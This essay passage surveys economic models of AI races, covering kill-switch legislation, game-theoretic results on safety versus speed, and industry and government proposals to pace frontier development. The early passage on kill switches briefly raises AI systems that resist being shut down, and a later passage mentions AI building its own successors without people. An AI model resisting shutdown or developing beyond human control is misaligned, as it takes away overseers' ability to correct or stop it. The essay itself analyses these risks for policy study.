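Other models differ on whether the danger ends when development stops. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the hazard comes only from developing the technology, so a firm that stops can keep using what it has built without further risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), existing systems stay dangerous as long as their capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed. If the threshold rises a fifth as fast as capability does in a race, the danger from one year of racing beyond it ends only after a four-year pause.

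At present, developers can stop the systems they run, and OpenAI paused training after the July break-ins. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that two House members have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of suspending or shutting them down. But the law could not ensure that the switch would work on a system that resisted being shut down.

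People can also lose the ability to shut down an AI even if it doesn't resist. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with enough computers can run a copy. Stopping may also become too expensive. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

### Shulman's objection

A working switch is useful only if the people who control it want to use it. Carl Shulman criticised Aschenbrenner's 2019 paper on this point, saying that modelling a single collective decision about consumption and danger is "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A commenter quoted his argument under the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*.

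He applies the same framework to nuclear weapons. If the whole world decided together how much to spend on detonating nuclear bombs in war, it would spend nothing, and there would be no arsenals. It would also have prepared for coronaviruses after the SARS outbreak and stopped Covid-19 early. Firms and states would face no competitive pressure to take AI risks that endanger everyone.

Real decision-makers bear only a small part of the global loss. Even the largest country has only a minority of the world's people, politicians care more about their own careers than about national outcomes, and each voter is a tiny share of those affected. Shulman adds that fear of conquest can motivate spending on war and dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are".

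His objection combines free-riding with rivalry, and rivalry weakens the case for growth more. Free-riding can be added to the 2019 model. In Aschenbrenner's illustration, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, a single planner puts about 6% of workers into safety. If the world consisted of four equal countries and each counted only the loss to its own citizens, each would put about 1.5% of its workers into safety. In the long run the hazard would be roughly four times as high as under one planner. It would still fall at the same percentage rate as people became richer, so humanity would still have a chance of surviving forever, though a smaller one.

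Rivalry can remove this chance. If a government regards defeat as no better than extinction, extra consumption gives it no reason to fall behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they find lagging behind a rival unacceptable. A race would also make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

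### A race to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already formalised this kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

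The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The paper finds a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own, under each of three assumptions about what the teams know.

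**No team knows any capability, even its own.** All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the gain is 0.01 × se/μ. The cost is 0.01/n, the extra chance of winning and then causing a disaster. The gain equals the cost when

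s = μ/(en),

or s is 1 if this formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

When each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. The strongest team wins, and weaker teams take bigger risks because they need them more.

**Every team knows every team's capability.** Let Δ be the capability gap between the leader and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by lowering its own safety level to s − Δ. Winning this way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so it gives up when s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level that keeps the runner-up from overtaking. If the gap is larger than e, the leader can be completely safe.

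These formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| μ | Enmity e | Teams | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. A higher μ does too, because teams then differ more in ability and gain less from skimping on safety. As μ approaches zero, their precautions fall to zero. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust, merging teams and directing research towards designs in which recklessness brings little advantage.

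Extra rivals usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

More surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. Teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. The paper calls this an information hazard.

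The model leaves out much that matters for AI. Teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, safety research never improves anyone's prospects, and nobody gets richer during the race. Because the model does not include consumption, greater wealth could make the race safer only by lowering enmity or changing the technology.

### Racing when people get richer

Currie's draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026) puts Jones's gamble into this kind of race. Two teams choose how long to use an AI that brings 10% growth and a 1% existential risk for each year of use. The team whose head start and AI use add up to more wins, and the loser receives only a fraction of the winner's consumption. The leader keeps using AI until the follower would rather lose than take the extra risk needed to overtake.

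Suppose γ is 1, the leader's head start is equivalent to 1.8 years of AI use, and the loser keeps 70% of the winner's consumption. A planner would run the AI for 40 years, with a 67% chance of survival. The race goes on for about 140 years, which lowers that chance to 25%. With a head start of 3.6 years or more, the leader can choose the planner's 40 years and still deter its rival.

The table applies Currie's formulas to other cases, keeping the head start at 1.8 years, and gives the chance of survival.

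| γ | One planner | Race, loser keeps 70% | Race, loser keeps 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 25% | about 1 in 220,000 |
| 2 | 96% | 88% | 65% |

This partly answers Shulman, because the race ends once both teams are rich enough to care more about staying alive than about winning. How soon it ends depends on γ and on how badly the loser fares. Currie bases his assumption that losing is fairly mild on Japan, whose income per person had reached about 77% of the American level by 1980. But a state at the start of a race may expect to fare much worse than Japan did. If losing were as bad as dying, the follower would always try to overtake, and the race would continue however rich both teams became.

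### Firms that share one catastrophe

Other recent work concerns companies, which have a narrower stake in survival than society does. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm whose rival has stopped keeps developing as long as the yearly percentage gain in its profits exceeds the yearly risk. If more development raised profits by 10% a year, the firm would accept a yearly risk of up to 10%, because it counts only the profits it would lose. Jones's society values a year of life at six years' consumption, so it would accept a yearly risk of at most 1.7% for 10% growth in consumption.

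Firms may race even when they expect to lose by it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Extra firms shift more of the industry's resources to speed, and above a critical number of firms, they keep racing although reaching the goal has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris (2026) account that a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not, "so they may as well participate". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result, because the catastrophe is common to all the racers and so cancels out when each one compares racing with waiting.

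Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that when few firms compete, giving them more resources can lower the risk, because they spend part of those resources on safety. The same help makes the race more dangerous when there are many firms. Limiting computing power can therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms.

Gan estimates how much competition adds to the danger. Each laboratory gains from reaching advanced AI early but bears only part of the hazard its speed creates. Under a common rule for all laboratories, another month of delay would be justified if it lowered cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A laboratory in a three-way race would accept the delay only if it lowered the hazard by at least 0.083, 33 times as much. Most of this difference comes from the contest for commercial leadership.

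| Who sets the pace | Length of the transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing laboratories | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 15 months | 81% |

The table illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast. Gan set the strength of the contest so that three racing laboratories would take 18 months, the AI Futures Project's figure. The contest's large role partly follows from that choice.

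Competition also cancels part of the benefit of safety work. If a regulator made every laboratory raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%, because the laboratories would feel safer and put more of their remaining computing power into speed. The first assumption, that effort lowers the risk, holds less well when nobody limits the race.

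There is also a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) matched participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. Volunteers in a simplified game are poor stand-ins for company directors, but the result fits the behaviour that Armstrong and his co-authors predicted.

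### When rivals can see each other stop

The newer models differ from *Racing to the Precipice* on the effect of information. Armstrong and his co-authors let teams choose only once, so what the teams learn can only tempt them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, two firms watch each other over time, and if one slows down, the other can do the same.

In *Racing to Ruin*, when the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If both can see immediately when a rival has stopped, they end the race at a limited level of technology. If they find out only after a delay, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium, because a firm that stops gives its rival a long lead before the rival responds. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival would never stop, disaster is certain.

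In this model, faster detection can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once. This happens at intermediate levels of trust, when faster detection tempts a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Even faster detection restores the equilibrium.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can also slow down and speed up again. When risk is low, they only race. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are possible, and at high risk constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster progress in safety favours restraint. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm that develops in secret can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is relevant to AI laboratories, which use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

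### Can the developers agree to slow down?

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories want tools that could slow development if this became necessary (Nolan, 2026). They also say that slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage, which Axios calls a classic prisoner's dilemma.

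Amodei turned this into a plan in September. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits on the pace, and the United States would seek coordination with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call for a slower pace.

Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. In his model, the accord can lower the risk through safety work but doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from moving faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says there is limited evidence about how well voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

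Amodei's November essay proposes binding law for the most advanced developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
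- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work.
- Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period limits speed, which the accord does not do. It is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that this has not happened yet but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. In Gan's model, a shared delay of 12 months lowers the risk from 75% to 47%. A single wait of 90 days is much shorter than that, but four would add up to about 12 months.

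Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that AI safety experts think Amodei's proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei argues in the essay that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. He gives no values for the capability thresholds, so nobody can yet tell how much they would slow development.

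President Trump dismissed the September call, calling the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that regulation could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The race models make this suspicion hard to settle. Gan's slow common pace maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, so a company could want it for profit alone. Bueno de Mesquita argues that firms may also support common rules because these ease the pressure to sacrifice safety. Companies with either motive would ask for the same law. Its merits depend on the size of the risk and on how the law treats new competitors.

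Anthropic has also acted alone, postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Economic models differ on what such restraint achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down when a firm credibly commits to more safety. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize for leading. If one of three laboratories slows slightly, the others slow only if that prize is more than three times what each company would be worth without it. Below that level, they speed up.

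Restraint between countries is harder still. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. Amodei would keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement, and he accepts that checking compliance would be difficult. In *Racing to Ruin*, restraint requires knowing whether rivals have slowed down. Embedded evaluators could give American companies that information about their domestic rivals. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither country could use it to verify how fast the other was developing AI.
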